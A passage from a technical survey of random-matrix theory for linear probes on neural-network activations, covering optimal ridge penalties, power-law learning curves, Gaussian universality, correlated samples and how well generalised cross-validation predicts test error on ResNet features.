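| low-variance directions | 0.05 (best) | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| high-variance directions | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 0.89 |
| low-variance directions | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | 0.19 |

When the penalties are tuned, the better predictor also has the better direction. For the first concept, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.73 lowers the excess risk by less than 0.05 but nearly doubles the cosine. A researcher who judges λ by prediction alone might not notice this difference, even though it would matter for steering with the weights.

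In the last two rows of the table, the weights shrink to zero, but their direction converges. For a yes-or-no concept, it converges to the direction of the difference between the two class means. This direction is the best estimate of β's direction in the table if the concept lies along the directions in which the activations vary most, and the worst if it doesn't.

### When alignment raises the error

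Alignment with high-variance directions helps prediction in this example, but *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) shows that it can also hurt. The paper studies unpenalised probes on activations with one strong direction and equal variance in all the others. For p > n, turning β towards the strong direction lowers the excess risk only if that direction's extra variance is more than (p/n)(p/n − 2) times the variance in any other direction. At seven dimensions per label, this threshold is 35 times. If the extra variance is instead p/n times the variance in any other direction, the error for a fully aligned concept grows without limit as p/n grows.

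Whether this result is bad for probes depends on what one holds fixed. Li and Sonthalia fix the length of β, so turning it towards the strong direction also increases the variance of the signal. With noiseless labels, variance 1 in ordinary directions and an extra p/n in the strong one, the signal variance is 1 for a perpendicular concept and 1 + p/n for an aligned one. As a share of signal variance, the error is 1 − n/p for the perpendicular concept and a quarter of that, (1 − n/p)/4, for the aligned one. This share is the more useful measure for probes because a concept's labels usually come on a fixed scale, such as years or 0 and 1.

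### Why the best penalty can be zero or negative

For uncorrelated features, the best penalty is σ²(p/n)/r², where r² is the squared length of β. With correlated features it depends on alignment too, as the example showed. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive a condition for the penalty that minimises the error on fresh labels for the training inputs. Write $s_j$ for the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance and $b_j$ for the component of β along the matching eigenvector. In the notation used here, their condition is

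$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\overline{b^2}},\qquad \overline{b^2}=\text{average of } b_j^2 \text{ with weights } \frac{s_j^2}{(s_j+\lambda)^3}.$$

If all the $b_j^2$ equal r²/p, this reduces to the old formula. Otherwise λ appears on both sides of the equation and is solved for by iteration, which provably converges when the noise is small enough. With β and σ² estimated from the sample, the method came close to the best possible error on new synthetic data, and it beat the old formula at high p/n and high noise.

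The best ridge penalty can even be negative. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, found in simulations and on real datasets that a positive penalty sometimes did no better than the minimum-norm solution. They also proved that the best penalty is negative when the covariance has a few strong directions and n is far below p.

The equation for κ shows why. When p exceeds n, κ is positive even at λ = 0, because the many low-variance directions act as a penalty. If there are very many of them, each with a tiny variance, they have roughly the same effect as increasing λ by their total variance divided by n. The best λ is then the ideal total penalty minus this amount, as *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) shows for added features that are pure noise. If this amount exceeds the ideal total, the best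 λ is negative.

Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, find that the best λ is negative when p exceeds n, the signal is strong relative to the noise, and the concept is aligned, which for them means that directions with larger variance also have larger squared weights $\beta_i^2$. When p is below n, the best λ is never negative. Their risk formula matched simulations with 300 examples and 600 dimensions.

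In the earlier case with 8,192 dimensions and 1,200 labels, the general formula gives a negative best λ only if the noise variance is below about 0.025% of the signal variance. If the same total variance in the low-variance directions were spread over infinitely many directions, the limit would be about 8%. The low-variance directions regularise well only when they far outnumber the labels. Otherwise the probe also uses them to fit noise, and a positive penalty is needed to prevent that. Seven dimensions per label are too few in this case. Concept labels are rarely clean enough to make a negative λ worth trying under such conditions, but if cross-validation picks the smallest λ on its grid, that does not necessarily indicate a mistake.

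### Power-law spectra and learning curves

A spectrum with only two variance levels is a simplification. Real spectra are often modeled as a power law, with the variance along direction i proportional to $i^{-a}$ for some a > 1. Suppose that the concept's signal variance $\lambda_i\beta_i^2$ also follows a power law, proportional to $i^{-b}$ with b > 1, and that p is much larger than n.

With little or no penalty, κ settles at a fixed multiple of $\lambda_n$, the variance of the n-th direction (about 2.5 times for a = 2). The probe therefore learns roughly the first n directions and misses the rest, whose signal adds up to about $n^{-(b-1)}$. With noiseless labels, the excess risk falls at that rate if b − 1 is at most 2a. For larger b, where the concept is more concentrated in the first directions, the rate stays at $n^{-2a}$ because ridge regression also shrinks the directions it learns.

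Label noise makes the error fall more slowly as n grows. If λ is chosen so that the probe fits only the first k directions, the missed signal adds about $k^{-(b-1)}$ to the excess risk and the noise adds about σ²k/n. The two terms balance when k is about $n^{1/b}$, and the excess risk then falls as $n^{-(b-1)/b}$. For b = 2, a tuned probe's error is proportional to 1/n with clean labels and $1/\sqrt n$ with noisy ones. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) derives these rates in a more general setting.

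If the penalty is too small, label noise puts a lower limit on the error. By Cheng and Montanari's formulas, the noise part of the excess risk tends to σ²(a − 1) as the penalty becomes negligible, however large n is, provided p is much larger. At a = 2, the total error then never falls below twice the label noise. The noise part vanishes only when the spectrum falls almost exactly as 1/i, with logarithmic corrections, and even then it shrinks only as fast as 1/log n.

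The rates for tuned probes depend on b, which includes alignment, and depend on a only through the cap at 2a. Wei and colleagues tested this on image networks, but their features were gradients rather than activations. For each image, they took the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all its weights. They estimated both exponents from the data and compared the predicted rate, b − 1, with the measured rate for tuned ridge regression. If β had equal weight in every direction, b would equal a and the predicted rate would be a − 1.

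| Features and images | a − 1 (spectrum only) | b − 1 (with alignment) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random weights, CIFAR-10 | 0.535 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, CIFAR-10 | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-34, random weights, CIFAR-100 | 0.482 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 0.257 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

The pretrained networks learn much faster than the random ones because more of the signal lies in their leading directions. The spectrum alone would predict the opposite, since pretraining here also spread the variance over more dimensions, making the feature variances fall off more slowly. The predicted exponents are slightly too high in all four rows, by about 3 to 14% of the measured value. The exponents are also small. At 0.124, halving the error takes about 270 times as many images.

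A power law like this ends when n approaches p. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses nearly unpenalised regression on a network's frozen last-layer features, whose spectrum follows a power law with exponent a. The error falls as $n^{-(a-1)}$ while n is below p, peaks near n = p, and then falls as p/n. So if a straight line is fitted on logarithmic axes using only points below n = p, its predictions for n above p can be badly wrong.

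### Bounds that do not fix p/n

The proportional regime assumes that p and n grow together, but a researcher has only one p and one n. Cheng and Montanari give the example of 1,000 examples in 50 dimensions, where one cannot tell from the data whether to treat p as fixed, proportional to n, or growing like $n^{2/3}$. They prove that the general formula holds without assuming any of these growth rates, with explicit error bounds for given n and Σ, even when p is infinite.

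Their theorems bound the formula's error relative to the excess risk. Earlier results allowed a fixed absolute error, which is uninformative once the excess risk is smaller than that error. In the proportional regime with a positive penalty, the relative bounds are about 1/n for the noise part and $1/\sqrt n$ for the missed signal, ignoring logarithms and arbitrarily small powers of n. The theorems also cover spectra that fall as a power law, where some variances are much smaller than others. This matters for activations because the older proportional theory usually required all variances to be of similar size. In simulations with Gaussian data and no penalty, the formula was accurate even in cases the theorems don't cover.

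Defilippis and colleagues extend the result to random features, where each of the p coordinates is a nonlinear function of the input with randomly drawn weights. Their formula has a relative error of about $n^{-1/2}+p^{-1/2}$ for typical spectra. As p goes to infinity, it reduces to the formula for E above with the same κ. For finite p, it also includes the error from having too few features, which more labels cannot remove. When a = 2 and b = 3, about $n^{1/3}$ random features are enough for the best possible rate. For 300 clothing images from FashionMNIST, the predicted errors closely matched the simulated ones across a range of p and λ.

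Both proofs assume that $x^\top Ax$ stays close to its average for every suitable fixed matrix A. The derivation of κ used this property to make all the $a_i$ equal. It holds when x has independent coordinates, up to a linear transformation, and under some weaker conditions. Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear features will not satisfy their version of the assumption, but they expect the formula to hold more widely.

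## When real activations can be treated as Gaussian and when they cannot

Activations are not Gaussian. After a ReLU, for instance, no coordinate is negative and many are exactly zero. The error formula for correlated features can still hold, because it requires only that the examples be independent and that $x^\top Ax$ stay close to its average, which is also true for many non-Gaussian vectors. Universality means a formula derived for Gaussian data also holds for other data with the same covariance.

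### Why squared error needs little beyond the covariance

Ridge regression uses the training set only through the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ and the average of $x_iy_i$. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) points out that the training and test errors of ridge regression therefore depend only on second-order statistics, which behave the same way for a broad class of distributions.

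Liao and Mahoney explain that a long random vector is usually far from its mean, and that two independent draws are almost perpendicular. But a single number computed from the whole vector, such as its squared length divided by its number of coordinates, hardly varies between draws because it averages over thousands of them. The test error of a ridge probe is computed from numbers of this kind.

For logistic probes, the shape of the score distribution matters as well as its variance, because the weights depend on the scores $x^\top w$ through a nonlinear function. A score that sums thousands of small contributions is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. This argument fails if the weights align with a direction in which the activations are clearly non-Gaussian, which can happen because a probe is meant to align its weights with one particular direction.

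### What the local law assumes

A probe's error depends on quantities such as $\beta^\top Q\beta$, with $Q=(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$ as before. *Anisotropic local laws for random matrices* (Knowles and Yin, 2014) proves that $v^\top Qw$ is close to its deterministic equivalent for any fixed unit vectors $v$ and $w$. At a fixed positive $\lambda$, the approximation error is about $1/\sqrt n$. The law is called "local" because it also resolves the spectrum almost down to single eigenvalues. Analyzing a ridge probe doesn't require that much detail, because the penalty blurs eigenvalue differences smaller than $\lambda$.

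These results assume that each activation has the form x = Tb, where T is any fixed matrix and the coordinates of b are independent with enough bounded moments. They also assume that p and n are comparable, that the largest eigenvalue of Σ stays bounded, and that the limiting spectrum is regular, with well-separated components and sharp edges. The first assumption is the hardest to defend for neural networks, because the coordinates of their activations depend on each other nonlinearly.

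Ma and Misiakiewicz (2026), in *The anisotropic local law for sample covariance matrices under quadratic-form concentration*, removed this assumption. They prove the same law for independent activations with mean zero and a common Σ, provided that

$$|x^\top Ax-\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma A)|\;\lesssim\;\|A\|_F$$

for every fixed A, up to small powers of n. Here $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The coordinates may otherwise depend on each other in any way. They still need a bounded Σ with a positive fraction of its eigenvalues above some fixed constant.

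Language models are unlikely to meet that last condition. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits a power law, $i^{-a}$, to the covariance spectra of language models' feed-forward activations. At a = 1.2 and p = 4,096, only 46 directions have at least 1% of the largest variance, and a wider layer would have no more. Cheng and Montanari's theorems allow such spectra, so concentration is the assumption most in doubt for language models.

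The power law may come from token frequencies. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives, under assumptions about how tokens are embedded, that the k-th largest variance is proportional to the frequency of the k-th most common token. An embedding layer has only one vector per token, so its activations take finitely many values, many of them rare, which casts doubt on concentration. Deeper layers mix in context, which may smooth the distribution.

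The spectrum alone cannot show whether activations can be treated as Gaussian. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) compares the spectra of hidden activations with the Marchenko-Pastur law and uses the differences to detect hallucinations. Such a difference can show that the coordinates are correlated, but the spectrum of correlated Gaussian vectors would also differ from the law.

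### From random networks to learned features

The strongest results for neural networks concern random weights. Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, send Gaussian inputs through several layers with random weights and train only the last layer. They prove that if the labels are a noisy linear function of the final activations, the ridge test error converges to the error obtained when Gaussian vectors with the same covariance replace those activations. The activation function must be Lipschitz and average zero on Gaussian input, as tanh does. They conjecture the same result for other convex losses, including the logistic loss, and for labels from a different network. Their simulations, with up to 1,200 input dimensions, agree closely with the conjecture.

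In these networks, each nonlinear layer has the same second-order statistics as a linear layer with independent noise added. As a result, when the layers are four times as wide as the input, the learning curve can have two error peaks, one where n equals the input dimension and one where n equals p. The activation function determines which peak shrinks with depth.

Random layers change the spectrum little. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) proves that if Gaussian inputs have a power-law spectrum, random features with a polynomial activation have a spectrum with the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors. Training can change the spectrum much more. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer network whose first layer is trained for one gradient step, followed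 by ridge regression on fresh examples. The inputs are d-dimensional and Gaussian, and the label depends on one projection, $s=w_\star^\top x$.

The outcome depends on the size of the step. With a learning rate of order $\sqrt d$, Gaussian universality survives, as earlier work had proved. With a rate of order d, the step adds a multiple $u_j$ of $w_\star$ to the weights of neuron j, which then computes

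$$\sigma(w_j^\top x+u_js).$$

The same number s now shifts every coordinate of the activation. This shared shift adds large isolated eigenvalues to the covariance. Dandi and colleagues show that it also changes the rest of the spectrum, including its tail.

It also breaks the concentration property. The squared length of the activation, divided by p, tends to an average of $\sigma(g+us)^2$ over a standard normal g and the shifts u, and this average changes with s. Inputs far along the learned direction give longer activations. A Gaussian description still works for inputs that share a value of s, and Dandi and colleagues use this structure to derive an exact formula for the ridge error. But the formula needs more information than Σ and β, and it covers only one step in a two-layer network.

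### Tests on real images

Loureiro and colleagues tested the Gaussian formula on real data. They estimated Σ, the mean squared label and the average of label times activation from all 70,000 images of a dataset, and used these estimates as the known population values in the formula. They then compared the formula's predictions with the results of ridge probes trained on smaller samples.

| Data and features | Loss | What is measured | Gaussian formula |
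|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, odd or even; raw pixels, random features, scattering transform | squared | squared error | matches, including the peak |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothes worn above or below the waist; features of a trained three-layer network | squared | squared error | matches at every stage of training |
| The same Fashion-MNIST features | squared | classification error | misses |
| CIFAR10-like images from a generative network, labelled by another network; learned features | logistic | classification error | matches |
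| Real greyscale CIFAR10 images, animal or not | logistic | classification error | misses |

The match on Fashion-MNIST is the most relevant to probes because the features are learned and strongly correlated. The hidden layer had 2,352 neurons, but after 200 epochs the covariance of its activations had rank only 380. However, the network had trained on the full dataset with the same labels, which is an easier case than reading out a concept it wasn't trained to predict. The predictions also became less accurate as n approached the full dataset size. Loureiro and colleagues attribute this to their label model, which allows a probe with enough data to reach zero error even though the real test error cannot reach zero.

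The CIFAR10 comparison does not isolate the cause of the failure, because both the images and the labels changed. The generated images were smooth functions of Gaussian noise, and such functions tend to preserve concentration. Their labels came from a known network, whereas the real images had real labels. On the real data, the measured scores differed from the predicted distribution mainly in the tails. Loureiro and colleagues leave open whether a different model of the labels would fix the prediction.

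### Clustered activations

A yes-or-no concept divides activations into at least two clusters. If each cluster is Gaussian, exact formulas exist for both ridge and logistic probes. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) studies non-Gaussian clusters. In its model, an activation is a sum of p independent factors, each along its own direction. A few factors are informative, meaning that their mean depends on the label y = ±1, and the others are noise.

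The noise factors can have almost any distribution without affecting the result, because the probe adds up many of them. The informative factors do not average out in this way. With one informative factor $sy+e$, where e has mean zero and variance 1, the probe's score on a new example is proportional to

$$sy+e+\tau g.$$

Here g is standard normal and τ measures the noise from all the other directions, relative to the concept. As the number of labels grows, τ shrinks and the score depends mostly on the shape of e.

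Suppose that e is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This could happen if affirmative and negated statements sat at different points along a truth direction, giving four clusters in place of two. For a ridge probe with $s=\sqrt2$, the accuracies are:

| τ | Accuracy if e were Gaussian | Accuracy with e = ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.7% | 89.8% |
| 0.2 | 91.7% | 99.0% |

The Gaussian formula is nearly right when there are few labels, but with many labels it predicts that accuracy will level off at 92%, while the real probe's accuracy approaches 100%.

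The choice of loss determines what else goes wrong:

- With squared loss, the fitted weights have the same distribution as for Gaussian clusters with the same means and covariances. The predicted squared error is right too, since it depends only on the mean and variance of the score. Only the accuracy differs.
- With logistic or squared hinge loss, the weights themselves change, so every prediction based on Gaussian clusters can fail.

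This matches the pattern on Fashion-MNIST, where the same ridge probes had the predicted squared error but not the predicted classification error.

The change in the weights can improve accuracy. In simulations with 200 dimensions and 800 examples, Mai and Liao found that logistic regression was more accurate than ridge with the best penalty when one informative factor took only the values ±1. Logistic regression was no better on Gaussian clusters with the same means and covariances. Squared loss is provably optimal for Gaussian clusters, but it cannot exploit other distribution shapes.

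Their theorem assumes that both classes have the same covariance, that the variances in all directions are comparable, and that the informative directions are perpendicular to the rest. Real activations violate at least the second assumption, so the exact formulas may not hold for them. Even so, the mechanism suggests plotting a probe's scores on new examples separately for each class. If either histogram is clearly non-Gaussian, a Gaussian formula for accuracy or AUROC is unreliable.

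### Unequal lengths and very large coordinates

With A set to the identity, the concentration condition requires all activations to have nearly the same length. For Gaussian activations, the squared length has a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/d}$, where $d=(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is an effective dimension. This is 2.2% for 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates and 14% for an effective dimension of 100. If the spread in real activations is much larger, the formula's assumptions fail.

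The standard model of unequal lengths is elliptical data, x = tz, where z is well behaved and t is a random scale. Mai and Liao review earlier work on it, including El Karoui's result that the ridge error depends on the distribution of t but not on that of z. The derivation of κ shows how. Scale t so that its mean square is 1. Removing example i from Q now produces the factor $t_i^2/(1+t_i^2a)$ in place of $1/(1+a)$, which gives

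$$\kappa=\lambda\Big/\operatorname{average}\!\left(\frac{t^2}{1+t^2a}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is a concave function of t², so spreading out the lengths lowers its average and raises κ. Long activations add less than their length suggests because the probe already fits them well, while short ones have little signal relative to the label noise.

Variation in activation lengths can more than double the excess risk without changing Σ. With uncorrelated coordinates, two labels per dimension and no penalty, the excess risk is σ² if all activations have equal lengths. It rises to 2.3σ² if half the activations have t² = 0.1 and half have t² = 1.9. The Gaussian formula would give σ² in both cases, even with a perfect measurement of Σ.

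Some language models also have "massive activations", a few coordinates that take enormous values on particular tokens. If a probe always reads the same token position and the coordinate is nearly constant there, subtracting the mean removes the problem. A coordinate that is large only occasionally causes more trouble. If it is zero except on one example in a thousand, it must be about 32 on that example to have variance 1. A training set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no such example. The coordinate's sample variance is then zero, and rescaling coordinates by their training variance cannot fix this.

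Dividing each activation by its length removes the variation in t. It also discards any information about the concept that the length carries, so one would have to compare probes trained with and without this step on held-out data.

### Dependent examples

Researchers often take many tokens from one document, or several versions of one prompt, and treat them as separate examples. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) extends the ridge formula to this case, for Gaussian data in which the covariance between coordinate i of example t and coordinate j of example s is $\Sigma_{ij}K_{ts}$. If the examples are independent, K = I. Correlation between examples multiplies λ in the equation for κ by a factor of at least 1, so a ridge probe behaves as if its penalty were larger.

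For least squares with p < n, their result reduces to an effective number of labels, $n_{\text{eff}}$, if the label noise has the same correlations as the activations. Let $k_t$ be the eigenvalues of K and choose c so that

$$\sum_{t=1}^n\frac{k_t}{k_t+c}=p,\qquad\text{then}\qquad \frac p{n_{\text{eff}}}=\frac1p\sum_{t=1}^n\left(\frac{k_t}{k_t+c}\right)^2 .$$

The excess risk is the usual $\sigma^2(p/n)/(1-p/n)$ with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in place of $n$. If a researcher takes ten tokens from each sentence, any two from the same sentence have correlation 0.9, and there are 20 tokens per dimension, then $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $0.137n$, so the ten tokens are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. With 4,096 dimensions, 81,920 tokens are equivalent to about 11,200 independent ones.

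The usual error estimates don't account for this loss. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) estimates test error from the training error and the sample eigenvalues, assuming independent training examples. The table gives errors in multiples of σ² for the same example. Its last column is the error on one more token from a sentence already in the training set, which is roughly what a random split of tokens would measure.

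| Training tokens | Training error | Ordinary GCV | Error on new sentences | Error on a new token from a training sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | – |
| Ten per sentence, correlation 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.58 | 0.63 |

GCV and the random split give roughly the same error estimate, which is less than half the error on new sentences. Both estimates fall below the label noise, because the held-out token shares most of its noise with tokens the probe has already fitted. Splitting by sentence or document avoids this.

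Atanasov and colleagues derive a corrected version of GCV, which needs an estimate of K. In simulations where each example was strongly correlated with about a hundred neighbours, the corrected version matched the true error and found the best λ, while ordinary GCV did neither. The correction requires the noise to have the same correlations as the activations. If labelling errors are independent from token to token, no correction based on the training error can work unless the noise level is known. The peak at n = p also becomes much sharper, because nearly identical activations with different labels force the weights to be large.

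Learning-curve exponents are more robust. For both exponential and power-law correlations, the error fell with n at the same rate as for independent examples, and only its size changed. A researcher could therefore predict the exponent of a probe's learning curve correctly and still be wrong about how many labels the probe needs. The power-law case resembles text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds that correlations between tokens decay roughly as a power of the distance between them, with two separate stages in WikiText, but correlations between activations may decay differently.

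Paired prompts do not fit the model $\Sigma_{ij}K_{ts}$. A true statement and its false counterpart have similar activations in most directions but should differ along the concept direction, so their correlation depends on the direction. These pairs can be more informative than independent examples because subtracting one activation from the other cancels the content they share.

Paraphrases with the same label act more like a penalty. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (Morisset, Durmus and Hardy, 2026) analyses ridge regression on frozen features when each example also appears in randomly transformed versions. If the transformations leave the label unchanged, averaging over them adds a term $w^\top\Lambda w$ to the training objective, where Λ is the average covariance of an example's transformed activations. For a probe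 trained on paraphrases, this term penalizes weight on directions that vary with wording. The paper's error formula matched experiments on synthetic Gaussian data, but it assumes that smooth functions of the network's inputs have Gaussian-like tails, which is harder to justify for text.

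## Image-network features and error estimates from training data

The general error formula requires the population covariance Σ and the concept direction β, which a person training a probe doesn't know. Generalised cross-validation (GCV) estimates the same test error from the training set alone. Wei and colleagues ran the first large test of GCV on trained networks. They proved that GCV works whenever the deterministic equivalent for ridge regression holds, though their error bound is weak for small penalties.

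### Gradients and last-layer activations

The networks were ResNets, a family of image classifiers, with 18 to 101 layers. Some had random weights, and others had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The regressions predicted the classes of five other datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST, Flowers-102 and Food-101. This setup is closer to concept probing than the Fashion-MNIST test by Loureiro and colleagues, where the network had been trained on the same labels that the probe predicted.

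The main experiments use the gradient features described earlier, which contain one derivative per weight. A ResNet-101 has 44 million weights, so even with all 75,750 Food-101 images, p/n is about 580. Ridge regression is still feasible because it needs only the n × n matrix of inner products between images. Wei and colleagues fitted one regression per class, on centred 0/1 labels, and summed the squared errors across classes. On this scale, always predicting zero has an error of at most 1.

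Probes normally use activations, but Wei and colleagues preferred gradients because they come closer to the performance of a fully fine-tuned network. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 6.7% for regression on gradients, 14.0% for regression on last-layer activations and 4.3% for fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 19.0%, 33.9% and 15.9%.

They repeated the GCV test on last-layer activations in an appendix, the case that matters most for probes. These activations have 512 dimensions in the two smaller ResNets and 2,048 in the two larger ones, so the experiments cover both p > n and p < n.

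### From leave-one-out errors to GCV

Leave-one-out cross-validation would seem to require n separate fits, but ridge regression needs only one. The identity that removed example i from Q in the earlier derivations also gives

$$y_i-x_i^\top\hat\beta=\frac{y_i-x_i^\top\hat\beta_{-i}}{1+a_i},\qquad a_i=\frac{x_i^\top Q_{-i}\,x_i}{n},$$

where $\hat\beta_{-i}$ are the weights fitted without example i. The error on a training example is therefore smaller than the error on the same example when left out, by a factor of $1+a_i$.

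GCV, which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, replaces the n separate factors with one. The average of $1/(1+a_i)$ over the training set is exactly the average of $\lambda/(\lambda+s_j)$, where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the eigenvalues of the n × n matrix of inner products divided by n. (These are the nonzero eigenvalues of the sample covariance, plus zeros if p < n.) So

$$\text{GCV}_\lambda=\frac{\text{training error}}{\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+s_j}\Big)^2}.$$

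When p < n and λ goes to zero, the average in the denominator approaches 1 − p/n, which is 0.104 with 3,584 dimensions and 4,000 labels. The expected training error of least squares is then 0.104σ². Dividing this by 0.104² gives an estimated test error of 9.62σ², close to the exact value of 9.64σ² for Gaussian activations.

When p > n and λ goes to zero, the training error and the GCV denominator both shrink to zero in proportion to λ², so their ratio has a finite limit. GCV can therefore distinguish a good probe from a bad one even when both fit every training label exactly.

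### Why GCV approaches the test error

For high-dimensional activations, all the $a_i$ are close to a single value $a$, and the effective regularisation κ equals λ(1 + $a$). The ratio of training error to test error is then about (λ/κ)², which the GCV denominator estimates.

The proof by Wei and colleagues takes a different route. It starts from the local law, which says that λQ is close to $\kappa(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}$, and treats label noise as a signal along one extra direction, so that $y=x^\top\beta$ exactly. In outline:

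1. The training error of ridge regression is $\lambda^2\beta^\top Q\hat\Sigma Q\beta$. The λ² cancels against the denominator of GCV, which leaves
$$\text{GCV}_\lambda=\Big(\frac1n\sum_j\frac1{\lambda+s_j}\Big)^{-2}\beta^\top Q\hat\Sigma Q\beta .$$
2. By the local law, the average of $1/(\lambda+s_j)$ is close to 1/κ, so the first factor is close to κ².
3. The matrix $Q\hat\Sigma Q$ is the derivative of λQ with respect to λ. Differentiating the deterministic equivalent instead gives
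$$\beta^\top Q\hat\Sigma Q\beta\approx\frac{d\kappa}{d\lambda}\,\beta^\top(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\Sigma(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\beta .$$
4. The product of the two factors is the general error formula. A second argument, also from the local law, shows that this formula is close to the error of the fitted probe.

Step 3 needs care because two functions can be close while their derivatives differ. Most of the technical work in the proof goes into ruling out that possibility.

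The denominator of GCV depends only on the eigenvalues, so alignment can affect the estimate only through the training error. In the earlier example with two variance levels, p/n = 2 and λ = 0.1, the correction multiplies the training error by 8.4 for both concepts. The training errors are 0.043 for the concept in the high-variance directions and 0.138 for the other. The corrected values, 0.36 and 1.16, match the test errors that the general formula predicts from Σ and β.

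The theorem bounds the distance between GCV and the error of the fitted probe by

$$n^{-1/2}\;\beta^\top\Sigma\beta\left[\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda}+\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n\lambda}\right)^{3/2}\right],$$

up to constants and small powers of n, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest population variance. It puts no condition on p/n, and it depends on the variance of the signal, whereas the earlier bound by Hastie and colleagues grows with the squared length of β. It also covers large gaps between training and test error. Several older analyses apply only if κ is at most 2λ, which means a test error of at most about four times the training error.

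For a fixed λ, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. But in their experiments Wei and colleagues set λ to a constant divided by n, which makes the first term in the brackets grow in proportion to n and the whole bound grow as $\sqrt n$. The theorem therefore does not explain why GCV worked at those penalties. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and call a better bound for such penalties an open problem.

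Later theory closes part of this gap. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove that GCV is close to the test error for a range of penalties at once, including zero. They still need assumptions about the spectrum and concentration, but not the bound on the sum of $\beta_i^2/\lambda_i$ that Cheng and Montanari's theorems require. That bound would be hard to satisfy with real image labels, because $\beta_i^2$ grows as $\lambda_i$ shrinks in the estimates below.

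Σ and β are unknown for real features, so Wei and colleagues could not check the local law directly and tested one of its consequences. If X is the matrix whose rows are the training features, then $y^\top(XX^\top+n\lambda I)^{-1}y$ should depend on n and λ only through κ, which they estimated from the sample eigenvalues. They plotted this quantity against κ for several models and datasets, and the curves for different n almost coincided.

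### How accurate the estimates were

Over 90% of the GCV predictions for gradient features were within 0.09 of the measured test error, in both absolute and relative terms. They were nearly perfect for large nλ and slightly off for small nλ. They were also accurate at the penalties with the lowest test error, where the training error was far below the test error. At a fixed nλ, the predictions tended to improve as n grew.

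Wei and colleagues compared GCV with two simpler predictors. The norm-based predictor is the length of the fitted weights divided by $\sqrt n$, a quantity used in many classical bounds on test error. The spectrum-only predictor is Dobriban and Wager's formula, which assumes β has no preferred direction. The table shows each predictor's correlation with the measured test error over all combinations of n and λ.

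| Features and images | GCV | Spectrum only | Norm-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random weights, Fashion-MNIST | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained, Flowers-102 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained, Food-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

A correlation alone would be weak evidence, since a predictor that always gave double the true value would have a correlation of 1. The 0.09 figure is stronger evidence because GCV has no constants to fit.

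For last-layer activations, Wei and colleagues plot predicted against measured error, without giving error figures or correlations, and conclude that GCV "continues to perform well". The evidence for activations of ordinary size is therefore qualitative, and the most precise numbers are for gradients with millions of dimensions.

### Why weight norms and eigenvalues are not enough

The norm-based predictor fails because the fitted weights get longer as the probe gets better. In unpenalised regression on a random ResNet-18's features of Fashion-MNIST images, their length grew faster than $\sqrt n$, while the test error fell and the training error stayed at zero. A classical bound that increases with $\|\hat\beta\|/\sqrt n$ would wrongly predict that test error rises with more data. With clean labels, the unpenalised weights are the projection of β onto the span of the training features. Each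 new image adds a direction to that span, so the projection can only get longer. It keeps growing because much of β's length lies in the many low-variance directions, which take many images to cover.

Wei and colleagues chose the spectrum-only predictor's signal strength and noise level to fit the measured test errors as closely as possible, which no practitioner could do. The predictor still did much worse than GCV on four of the five datasets, so those two numbers and the eigenvalues cannot replace information about how real labels align with the eigenvectors.

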